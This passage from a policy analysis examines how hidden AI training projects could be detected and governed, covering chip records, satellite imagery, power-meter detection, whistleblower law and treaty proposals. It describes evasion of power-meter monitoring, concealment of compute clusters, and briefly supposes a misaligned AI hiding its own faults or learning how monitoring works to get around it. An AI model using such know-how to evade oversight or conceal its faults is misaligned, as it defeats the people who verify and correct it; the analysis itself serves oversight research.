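The number of people who know a secret is a poor guide to how long it will last, because that also depends heavily on how likely each person is to expose it. If each of He Jiankui's sixty outsiders had known for a year and had the 1% yearly chance of exposing the project used earlier, there would be a 55% probability that all of them kept quiet. If the chance were 5% each, that probability would be under 5%, and their silence would be hard to explain. This calculation is simplified, since many of them learned later.

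Biopreparat had 30,000 people over 14 years, or 420,000 person-years, and one decisive defection. That suggests a yearly chance of exposure per person thousands of times lower than 1%. The comparison is crude because most of those workers knew little, and Soviet citizens could not leave freely or speak to a free press. He Jiankui's American confidants, by contrast, could have called a reporter without much fear of punishment.

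Some of his confidants may not have known whom to tell. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, propose an international channel for reporting such experiments. Theranos' employees had a regulator to complain to, and one complaint led to an inspection. Even so, Shultz and Cheung faced legal threats, and Shultz's parents paid large legal bills.

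### What carries over to AI

Every project in the table eventually became known, so the table can't show how often secret projects stay hidden. It also makes secret projects look more harmful than they are, because harm attracts attention. Suppose there have been 100 secret projects, 20 of which did serious harm. If half of the harmful ones and 5% of the others became public, we would know about 14 projects, 10 of them harmful. Someone who studied only the known cases would put the rate of serious harm at 71%, when the true rate is 20%.

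Two of the four cases were also run by states, which can jail people for talking, hide spending in a military budget and keep working after exposure, while a private sponsor relies on lawyers and confidentiality agreements. He Jiankui and Theranos are therefore better evidence about the founder with thirty engineers, and Biopreparat is better evidence about a government that cheats on an AI treaty.

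All four projects left physical evidence or people who could be examined: children with edited DNA, patients with contradictory test results, victims downwind of an anthrax plant, and whole towns built to make uranium and plutonium. An AI project needs chips and electricity, but its main product is a file that someone can copy or delete in minutes. If its system broke into a distant company's computers, investigators might find the damage but be unable to trace it to the project. But computers can keep detailed logs, which would be more useful than the Sverdlovsk logbook with its missing entry if somebody preserved them and let investigators see them.

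A misaligned AI system might hide its own faults, which none of the earlier technologies could do, so the historical cases could understate how easily a small team could mislead itself. And if AI agents did most of the work, a hidden project might have no employee like Shultz or Cheung to expose it.

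## Finding an undeclared project

An investigator looking for a hidden AI project can search for its equipment or its people. To train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the founder with thirty engineers would need about 10,000 H100s for most of a year, a building to put them in, and about 10 megawatts of electricity. Outsiders might notice any of these. A small group hiding a new model inside a known laboratory would be harder to detect this way, because people already expect the laboratory to have large buildings full of chips.

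### Chip records

Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales are a good place to start. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because the total matches Epoch AI's count in that unit.

Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese buyers and 3.4 million to "other" owners. Epoch AI thinks these are mostly smaller cloud companies, along with research laboratories, state-backed projects and businesses that buy their own hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could identify many of these owners too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is a hundred times what the founder needs.

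The estimates are also too rough to reveal a project of the founder's size. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its count of Oracle's chips that had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, enough for a hundred projects like the founder's. Epoch AI works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, so a government that could demand sales records from Nvidia would have much more accurate estimates.

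Even perfect sales records would show only who owns a chip, not who uses it. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so in its data OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the compute they use. If the founder rented chips, an investigator would need the cloud company's customer records or the founder's bank records. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, 10,000 H100s cost about $20 million a month to rent, and a payment that large should be easy to spot in the right account.

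Sales records are least reliable when buyers are already breaking the law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Its central estimate is 660,000, about a third of the AI compute in China. The founder's 10,000 chips would be 1.5% of that central estimate.

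Comparing records from different sources can expose some of these gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The mismatch suggests that a lot of hardware is missing from Malaysia's export records, but it doesn't show which building the hardware went to.

Investigators also have to find the building that houses the project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* located 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the world total at the time. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Since coverage has grown this much, most chips without a known location are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued yet.

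Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases, then studies satellite images and building permits. This works best for big projects. The 96 sites Epoch AI now lists average about 157 megawatts of computing equipment, roughly sixteen times the founder's total. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure to find, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute.

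### Satellite images

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large cluster needs cooling equipment that may be visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 megawatts of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small would be unusual.

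Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of a satellite-image classifier written by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). They don't give the total sample size. If it included 20 large sites, the true miss rate for such sites could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100, the limit would be 3%. Because only four small sites were tested, the true detection rate for them could be as high as 53%.

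This is also a single analysis using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it shows detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but does not rule it out below that size. Intelligence agencies may have better images and methods.

Below 10 megawatts, the cooling equipment stops being distinctive:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
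|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A nationwide search would also produce false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them would produce about 5,900 false alarms, so investigators would need another way to narrow the list.

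### Electricity records

A training cluster draws a lot of power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. An electricity company could therefore search its records for customers with a high, steady load. It would notice a customer drawing ten megawatts, because that is roughly what 9,000 American homes use.

But many innocent customers have the same pattern. The data-centre counts in the table come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought they had probably missed some. If every data centre above 10 megawatts set off an alarm and exactly one housed a hidden project, the chance that a given alarm was the right one would be between 1 in 335 and 1 in 1,325. Ten inspection teams, each checking one site a week, would need eight months to two and a half years to visit them all. If the threshold were 0.1 megawatts, they would need 19 to 58 years.

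Other innocent customers besides data centres use a lot of electricity around the clock. They include smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. An investigator could rule out most of these businesses by comparing electricity records with lists of known sites. Any customers left would be more suspicious, but the search would require the cooperation of electricity companies, which a foreign government might not allow.

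### Power meters at declared sites

A company might openly run a data centre and tell inspectors that it only answers customers' questions there, while secretly training a new model. A power meter might reveal the training, though satellite images can't. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea with simulated data.

Training usually repeats a cycle about once a second in which the chips calculate, using a lot of power, and then exchange results, using less. Ordinary use of a model has no regular rhythm because requests arrive at different times and vary in length. Kimpson and colleagues wrote software that searches a power meter's readings for the training rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down, using a technique borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

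They generated 200 five-minute recordings of a data centre dominated by training and 200 of one dominated by ordinary use, both with a few smaller jobs in the background. When the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, the software detected at least 96% of the training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that expected a fixed rhythm did well when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but caught only 23% of the runs when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

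With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an innocent site would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site. In 2,000 simulated days of ordinary use, this method raised three false alarms. If inspectors metered 500 innocent data centres, they would expect about one false alarm in total.

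The study also tested eight kinds of evasion, and most barely worked. The most successful version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the day-long method still caught 87% of the runs that used it. Watching longer would hardly help catch the 26 runs that escaped, because in 25 of them the evidence wasn't building up over time. In an experiment with a very small model, this version increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. If that held for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, it would add $180 million to $230 million to the cost of renting compute.

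These results come from a model of data centre power use, not from measurements at a real data centre. The training part of the model uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the part for ordinary use themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. They also report that some innocent work, such as running an AI model on a large batch of test questions, could trigger the detector. Other researchers found some support on real hardware when they clamped a much faster sensor to a chip's power cables and correctly identified training 97% of the time. However, that sensor has to be inside the server, where an inspector is less likely to get access.

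Metering can't find the founder's project because someone has to know where to install the meter. It is more useful for treaty inspections or for checking what a known laboratory does between reports to a regulator.

### Hiring, publications and suppliers

A project of any size also has to recruit people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how governments might enforce a ban on some AI research, suggests using financial intelligence to look for unusual hiring and chip rentals, and interviewing researchers and people close to them. Investigators could also pose as recruiters for an illegal project to see who was willing to join. Most of these methods assume that the work is illegal, but the founder may not be breaking any law, so the police might have no grounds to investigate.

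Researchers who suddenly stop publishing can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue in AI because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, and a researcher who stops publishing has usually just taken a job at one of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that public sources will mainly help catch people who break the rules carelessly.

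Suppliers may be the first to know about a new data centre, because it needs transformers, cooling equipment, networking gear and backup power as well as chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that suppliers' public statements and private sales documents could help reveal hidden sites, which inspectors could then visit. However, suppliers often can't tell what a customer will use the equipment for, and a 10-megawatt order is small in an industry that now builds sites a hundred times larger.

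### Whistleblowers

Insiders can tell investigators things that satellite images and electricity records can't show, such as what the system does and who controls it. The Soviet biological weapons programme and Theranos were both exposed largely through insiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that people working on a secret AI project might report it because they fear the technology.

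Whether staff speak up depends partly on what could happen to them. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after they became public and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

California's SB 53 now prohibits some agreements of this kind. A frontier developer of any size may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. Large frontier developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

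The protection depends on how much compute the developer used, not on whether it has registered or filed anything, so the founder's 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP model is big enough to qualify. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most engineers and all contractors. An older California law protects employees of any company who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but it wouldn't help an engineer who thought the project was legal but dangerous.

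The EU's protection is much broader. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees and job applicants, whether or not the company has told regulators it exists. Companies with fewer than 50 workers, like the founder's, generally don't need an internal reporting channel, but the engineers could go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous tips online since November 2025.

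To be protected, a European whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. An engineer who reported the founder would therefore probably stay protected even if a court later decided that the AI Act didn't cover the project.

American federal law has no equivalent for AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays for tips about fraud against investors, but a sponsor who funds a project alone has no investors to defraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors, with no minimum for compute or revenue. It would protect reports of serious danger even if nobody had broken a law. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then.

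The definition of a covered employee could greatly affect the chance of a report. If each of the thirty engineers has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, as assumed earlier, there is a 26% chance that at least one does. If legal protection raises a person's chance to 3%, covering all thirty raises the chance of a report to 60%, while covering only three who work on safety raises it to 30%. The 1% and 3% figures are made up, and the three safety staff might be the most likely to report anyway.

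### Combining two signals

Weak evidence from two sources can be much more useful than evidence from either alone. Suppose investigators have a list of 1,001 sites with high, steady power use, and exactly one houses a hidden project. They study satellite images with a method that flags 80% of hidden projects and 5% of innocent sites. The method would flag about 50 innocent sites, so a flagged site has only a 1.6% chance of housing the project.

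They then look for unusual hiring by the companies that use the flagged sites. Suppose this second check flags 50% of hidden projects and 2% of innocent sites. Only about one of the 50 innocent sites will now have both flags. The chance that a site with both flags is the right one is

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02) = 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%.

This is high enough to justify a visit, but the hidden project has only a 40% chance of triggering both flags. Visiting every site with at least one flag would give investigators a 90% chance of finding the project, but they would also have to visit about 69 innocent sites.

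The calculation also depends on the two signals being independent. An ordinary AI start-up has both chips and machine-learning engineers, so an innocent site that looks suspicious from above may also look suspicious in hiring records. If 20% of the innocent sites with the first flag also got the second, the chance that a site with both flags was the hidden project would fall from 29% to about 4%. It would also fall to about 4% if the signals were independent but the list had only a 10% chance of including a hidden project.

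Deliberate concealment lowers the odds of discovery further, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it could hide even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before an agreement. That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The researchers say they are very uncertain about this, and few private sponsors could match a state's resources.

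### Why tracking chips is often easier than finding buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories can make the necessary chips, while hundreds or thousands of buildings could house them. Inspecting every large site would waste a lot of time and might expose unrelated government secrets, because most data centres don't do AI work. The paper cites an estimate that AI accounted for less than 20% of data centres' electricity use. Companies can also train one model across several data centres, as Google did with an early version of Gemini, so a building's size is an unreliable guide to the size of a training run.

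In the simplest version of chip tracking, inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none left. New chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the reply. Light travels about 1,200 kilometres in 4 milliseconds, so a chip that replied within that time couldn't be more than 600 kilometres away. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection against tampering.

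Tracking doesn't remove the need to search for the millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of them to come under monitoring when their owners declare them at the start of an agreement. Investigators would then have to find only the undeclared ones, and if tracking worked, no new chips would reach hidden sites. The smuggling figures suggest that tracking wouldn't work perfectly. Tracking would also require new rules, since Nvidia doesn't currently have to tell a regulator where each chip is.

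Both methods get harder as AI becomes more efficient, especially searching for buildings. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, the made-up rate used earlier, while chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, a rate that Scher and Thiergart cite. The power needed would fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year, so a project that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 1 megawatt in two years. The classifier missed every site in that range. Chip tracking would still work at that size because inspectors follow each chip individually, though they would have to monitor many more owners.

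Projects that try to keep up with the leading companies are becoming easier to see because they need more and more power. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But a sponsor who only wants to run a downloaded open-weight model might need 64 chips, which draw about 70 kilowatts. No satellite would pick that out, and the electricity company would see nothing unusual, so an investigator would probably have to hear about it from someone who knew.

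## Choosing a response and weighing its side effects

Governments can't count on finding every hidden project, so they also have to decide what to require of AI developers before anything goes wrong. The table shows which of the four kinds of case each of five responses covers: an unreleased model inside a known laboratory, a private undisclosed project, unsanctioned work by an insider, and a covert project that breaks a ban.

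| Response | Cases it reaches | Who would run it | Main cost | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of internal models | Unreleased models | Companies, reporting to the public and regulators | Staff time, and some risk of helping rivals or attackers | Partly law in California, and in New York from January |
| Outside audits and shared access | Unreleased models and unsanctioned work | Independent auditors or resident inspectors | Auditors' time and a risk of leaks | Mostly voluntary |
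| Customer identification and chip registration | Private projects and covert projects that need many chips | Cloud companies, chip makers and export officials | Less privacy and more paperwork | American rules aimed mainly at China |
| Registration or licensing by compute | Private projects | A national regulator | Paperwork, or delay if a licence is needed | Notification in the EU for models the AI Act covers |
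| International agreement | Covert projects, and any other project above its limits | A treaty body with inspectors | Intrusive inspection and slower AI progress | Proposals only |

### Disclosing internal models

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst with quite different views on AI regulation, proposed four kinds of transparency in *Time* magazine. Companies would announce when a model in development first reached a major new capability, publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, publish their arguments for believing a system is safe, and protect employees who raise concerns. The announcement rule matters most for secrecy because it applies before release. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to disclose its mathematics results even if it had wanted to keep them secret.

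Charnock and colleagues specify in more detail what a company should report about any model its staff use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or maintaining the training software, even if the public can use the same model. They group their questions into four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a company would report | Main risk of disclosing it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
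| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing that these models use | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Publish rough figures or wait a while, and give regulators the details |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human direction | Rivals learn how the company works | Publish only a general summary |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors its models and tests that monitoring | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to get around it | Give the details only to trusted outsiders |
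| Governance | Who has access; which uses the company prohibits | Companies look less hard for faults they would have to reveal | Let outsiders review the company in confidence |

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. If a company would answer only four questions, Charnock and colleagues would ask which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training software an expert reviews.

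These questions are a sensible minimum for spotting misalignment, but they are inadequate for spotting a plan to seize power because they don't cover who has access. If a company reported that five people could use its newest model, down from 500 three months earlier, that might be the clearest warning the public would get, and rivals would learn very little from it.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a report was true. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators could later use the written record against them. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary company, but less so if the executive who approves the reports has something to hide.

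### Outside audits and shared access

Auditors can check some of these claims. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Six American companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. These auditors could do similar work, but they will answer to the companies' own boards.

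*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers stronger checks, including full-time auditors from an outside authority, like the inspectors at American nuclear plants. An AI system could also read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found a breach, which would protect trade secrets. Somebody would have to check that the AI reviewer worked well and that nobody had tricked it.

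The paper also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Suppose each has an 80% chance of signing a false statement under pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that all five sign is 0.8⁵, or 33%. But if one boss picked all five for their loyalty, the chance would be closer to 80%, and five signatures would be little better evidence than one.

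With shared access, a second group, such as independent scientists or government testers, could use an unreleased model over a supervised connection without holding its weights. The head of the company would then no longer have sole use of it. However, each new user could also misuse the model or leak what it can do. If the second group is a government that wants more power for itself, sharing could make a coup easier.

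### Customer identification and chip registration

A cloud company can ask customers who they are, who owns them and what they plan to run, then refuse or report suspicious orders. This could reveal a private project before training starts, if the sponsor rents chips.

The United States now requires some of these checks, mainly to keep computing power from China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will give certain foreign customers remote access to a large amount of computing power. It covers customers based in, or controlled from, China and other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data centre's operator won't disclose enough about its customers and the supplier can't resolve the doubt, the government presumes that the supplier knew, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On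 Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. The founder's 10,000 chips are about thirteen times that. But the rule doesn't cover an American founder who rents chips in the United States.

Renting through an intermediary doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may need to know about their customers' customers. The rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, and had backed a bill to give it the authority to restrict it.

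An earlier proposal focused more directly on training. DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* explains that it would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report deals that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks. The proposal also left out domestic customers, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

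Extending the checks to domestic customers who rent more than, say, 1,000 H100s would affect few people, since the rent would be about $2 million a month. But it would give the government a list of who is doing large-scale AI work. Cloud companies that build their own models could also learn more about their rivals' plans, unless customers sent the sensitive answers straight to a regulator.

No cloud company oversees a founder who buys chips. A register would address this by recording each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards, including any resale. The Chip Security Act would create part of such a system for chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century,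 but had not yet passed this one at the time of the report.

The March version of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them illegally. The department could choose on-site audits, statements from companies or signals that reveal a chip's location. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

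Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, when inspectors need to arrive at random or with very little notice. In the founder's case, the bigger gap is that the bill doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States.

### Registration or licensing based on compute

Legislators could also close the revenue gap in the state laws by covering anyone who trains a model above a set amount of compute. They could require the founder to register, which would mean telling a regulator who was paying, where the chips were and how large the training run would be, or to get a license from the regulator before starting.

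Koopmanschap and Barten compare two international proposals, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre. Both would require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither California nor New York requires a licence for training, and the EU requires only notification.

A register would help even if a hidden project ignored it, because failing to register would be an offence, and investigators could seek a warrant without first proving that the model was dangerous. Under a licensing system, a regulator could stop a dangerous run before it began, which isn't possible with a register alone. But the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and METR has found it hard to rule out danger even in finished models. Registration therefore looks like the better first step, with licensing for the largest runs if regulators learn to predict which are dangerous.

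Regulators would have to lower the threshold of either system as training became more efficient, which would bring in more and more small developers.

Lau and colleagues report that AI strongly influenced many voters' choices in November's elections, but that some incoming committee leaders in Congress are resisting a special AI panel that would take over part of their work. States may act sooner than Congress.

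### The 2025 draft agreement

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ FLOP.

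Owners would also have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster could therefore run small experiments but could not finish a banned training run in a reasonable time.

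Koopmanschap and Barten found that other proposals set higher limits. The table converts their limits on processing speed into a number of H100s, counting each as 10¹⁵ operations a second. It also includes a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training it bans | Training that needs approval or a licence | Hardware limits | Main means of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | Inspectors on site, cameras and short-notice visits |
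| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | Inspectors on site, cameras, short-notice visits and customer checks |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 | Inspectors on site and customer checks |
| Aguirre | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 | Mathematical proof of what the chips trained |

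The first two proposals would make the founder's run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP illegal, and the others would require a licence for it. Only Scher and colleagues' draft would require monitoring of a sponsor with 64 H100s for a downloaded model.

The low limits require much more inspection. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts, and few sites are that large. A limit of 16 chips would also cover universities and small companies. For each monitored training run, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute needed, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run. Members could also demand short-notice inspections of suspected sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that none has ever used it.

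If a country or group kept trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, carry out cyberattacks or military strikes. People could still use existing models and develop narrow systems for things like medical diagnosis, but they might have to do without better general-purpose AI for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't currently willing to agree to this. They propose that governments start with smaller steps, such as warning each other of large training runs.

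### How restrictions can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several concern secrecy. Work could move underground or to less scrupulous developers, countries could cheat on a treaty, and a strong enforcement apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism.

A ban that drives some projects underground can still reduce the total risk if it stops enough of the others. Suppose, as in the made-up example at the start, that each of ten projects would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe in the open and 3% in secret. A ban that stops five and drives five underground cuts the expected number of catastrophes from 0.20 to 0.15. It would do net harm only if more than two-thirds of the projects continued. If secrecy made each project five times as dangerous, the ban would do net harm if more than one-fifth continued. Fear of closure could also make the remaining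 hidden sponsors launch earlier, raising the risk from each. Registration gives honest developers much less reason to hide than a ban does.

MIRI, which supports the draft, addresses cheating in detail in a follow-up post, arguing that inspectors could find most existing chips and track nearly all new ones. But one person who helped write the draft guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. A project that gathered even 10,000 of them could complete a training run a hundred times the draft's limit in under a year.

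The draft therefore also restricts research. The post argues that progress depends heavily on a few hundred experts, and its author guesses that it would fall to about a third of its current pace if the top 500 stopped. Governments could interview these people and place auditors where they work. Unmonitored chips would gradually wear out, and the threat of force would deter governments from cheating. The post notes that AI doing its own research would weaken this plan. AI already leads part of the research at Anthropic, and copies of a model are much harder to watch than 500 people.

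A reader asked what would stop a drug cartel from buying up unwanted chips and hiring disgruntled researchers. The author replied that chips would still have a legal market, because people could keep running existing models, and that few experts would join a cartel. Those obstacles would probably stop most criminals, but they might not stop a rich sponsor who already has chips and a loyal staff.

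The research restrictions also address another of Bostrom's concerns, that developers might make a sudden and dangerous jump when a ban ends. If a ban stopped large training runs for five years while methods kept improving threefold a year, the historical rate the draft cites, developers could then get 3⁵, or 243, times as much from the same compute. Restricting research would limit that jump, but it would require far more surveillance than counting chips.

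Some possible surveillance is very intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers installing monitoring software on researchers' work devices and giving researchers lie-detector tests, though it acknowledges that scientists haven't shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening. A government could use the same powers against critics or political opponents.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They also suggest limiting the inspectors' powers and putting them under several countries' control. Their comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. If it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time before it prevented anything.

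Compliance costs would fall disproportionately on small researchers. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be about 2% of the founder's training budget but ten times the price of a 16-chip cluster. Rules can also protect the largest companies. Under the draft, today's leaders could keep selling models they trained before the ban, while no newcomer could legally train a better one. A government could reduce these effects by offering small laboratories free inspections and requiring the leaders to license their old models to rivals, but the leaders would probably fight the licensing requirement.

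Bostrom sees fewer dangers in a pause by a developer that is already ahead, since it needs no enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. If American and Chinese projects are equally advanced, he suggests both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. This would require much less inspection than a limit of 16 chips, but it would do nothing about a small hidden project.

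### A suspected private cluster

Suppose investigators find a 10-megawatt site with two independent warning signs, like the one in the previous section that had a 29% chance of housing a hidden project. If they raided it immediately, there would be a 71% chance that the business was innocent.

They should start with chip sales and cloud records, which they can check quietly. Suppose those records look suspicious for 90% of hidden projects and 10% of innocent sites. A suspicious result would raise the probability to

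(0.29 × 0.9) ÷ (0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.1), or about 79%.

A clean result would lower it to about 4%, and the investigators could move on.

At 79%, a visit is clearly worthwhile, but the investigators need a legal reason to enter, and the founder may not have broken any current American law. Registration based on compute is therefore the most useful new power for this case, because the investigators could tell a judge that someone appeared to be training an unregistered model above the compute limit. Chip records would supply much of the evidence.

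If investigators found a large model, they should secure the weights and logs, disconnect the system from the internet and have outside experts test it before anyone used it again. If the system passed, the project could register and continue. Offering sponsors this outcome in advance would give them some reason to come forward, whereas automatic closure would encourage them to hurry. A project that had knowingly broken a treaty ban would need to stop, because letting it continue would reward cheating.

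### An unsanctioned project inside a known laboratory

Suppose an engineer at a known laboratory reports that a manager has been using 2,000 of the company's H100s to train a private version of its newest model. The company bought the chips legally and has registered everything it should, so customer checks and licensing would help little. If the company has the equivalent of a million H100s, the manager is using 0.2% of them, too few to stand out in company-wide figures.

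A quarterly report might also come too late. In 90 days, 2,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a lot of further training for a model already near the frontier. The company's own records are available much sooner. Security staff who don't work for the manager should stop the job, suspend the manager's access, and save the logs, training data and weights, because nobody could find out what the model was for if it were deleted.

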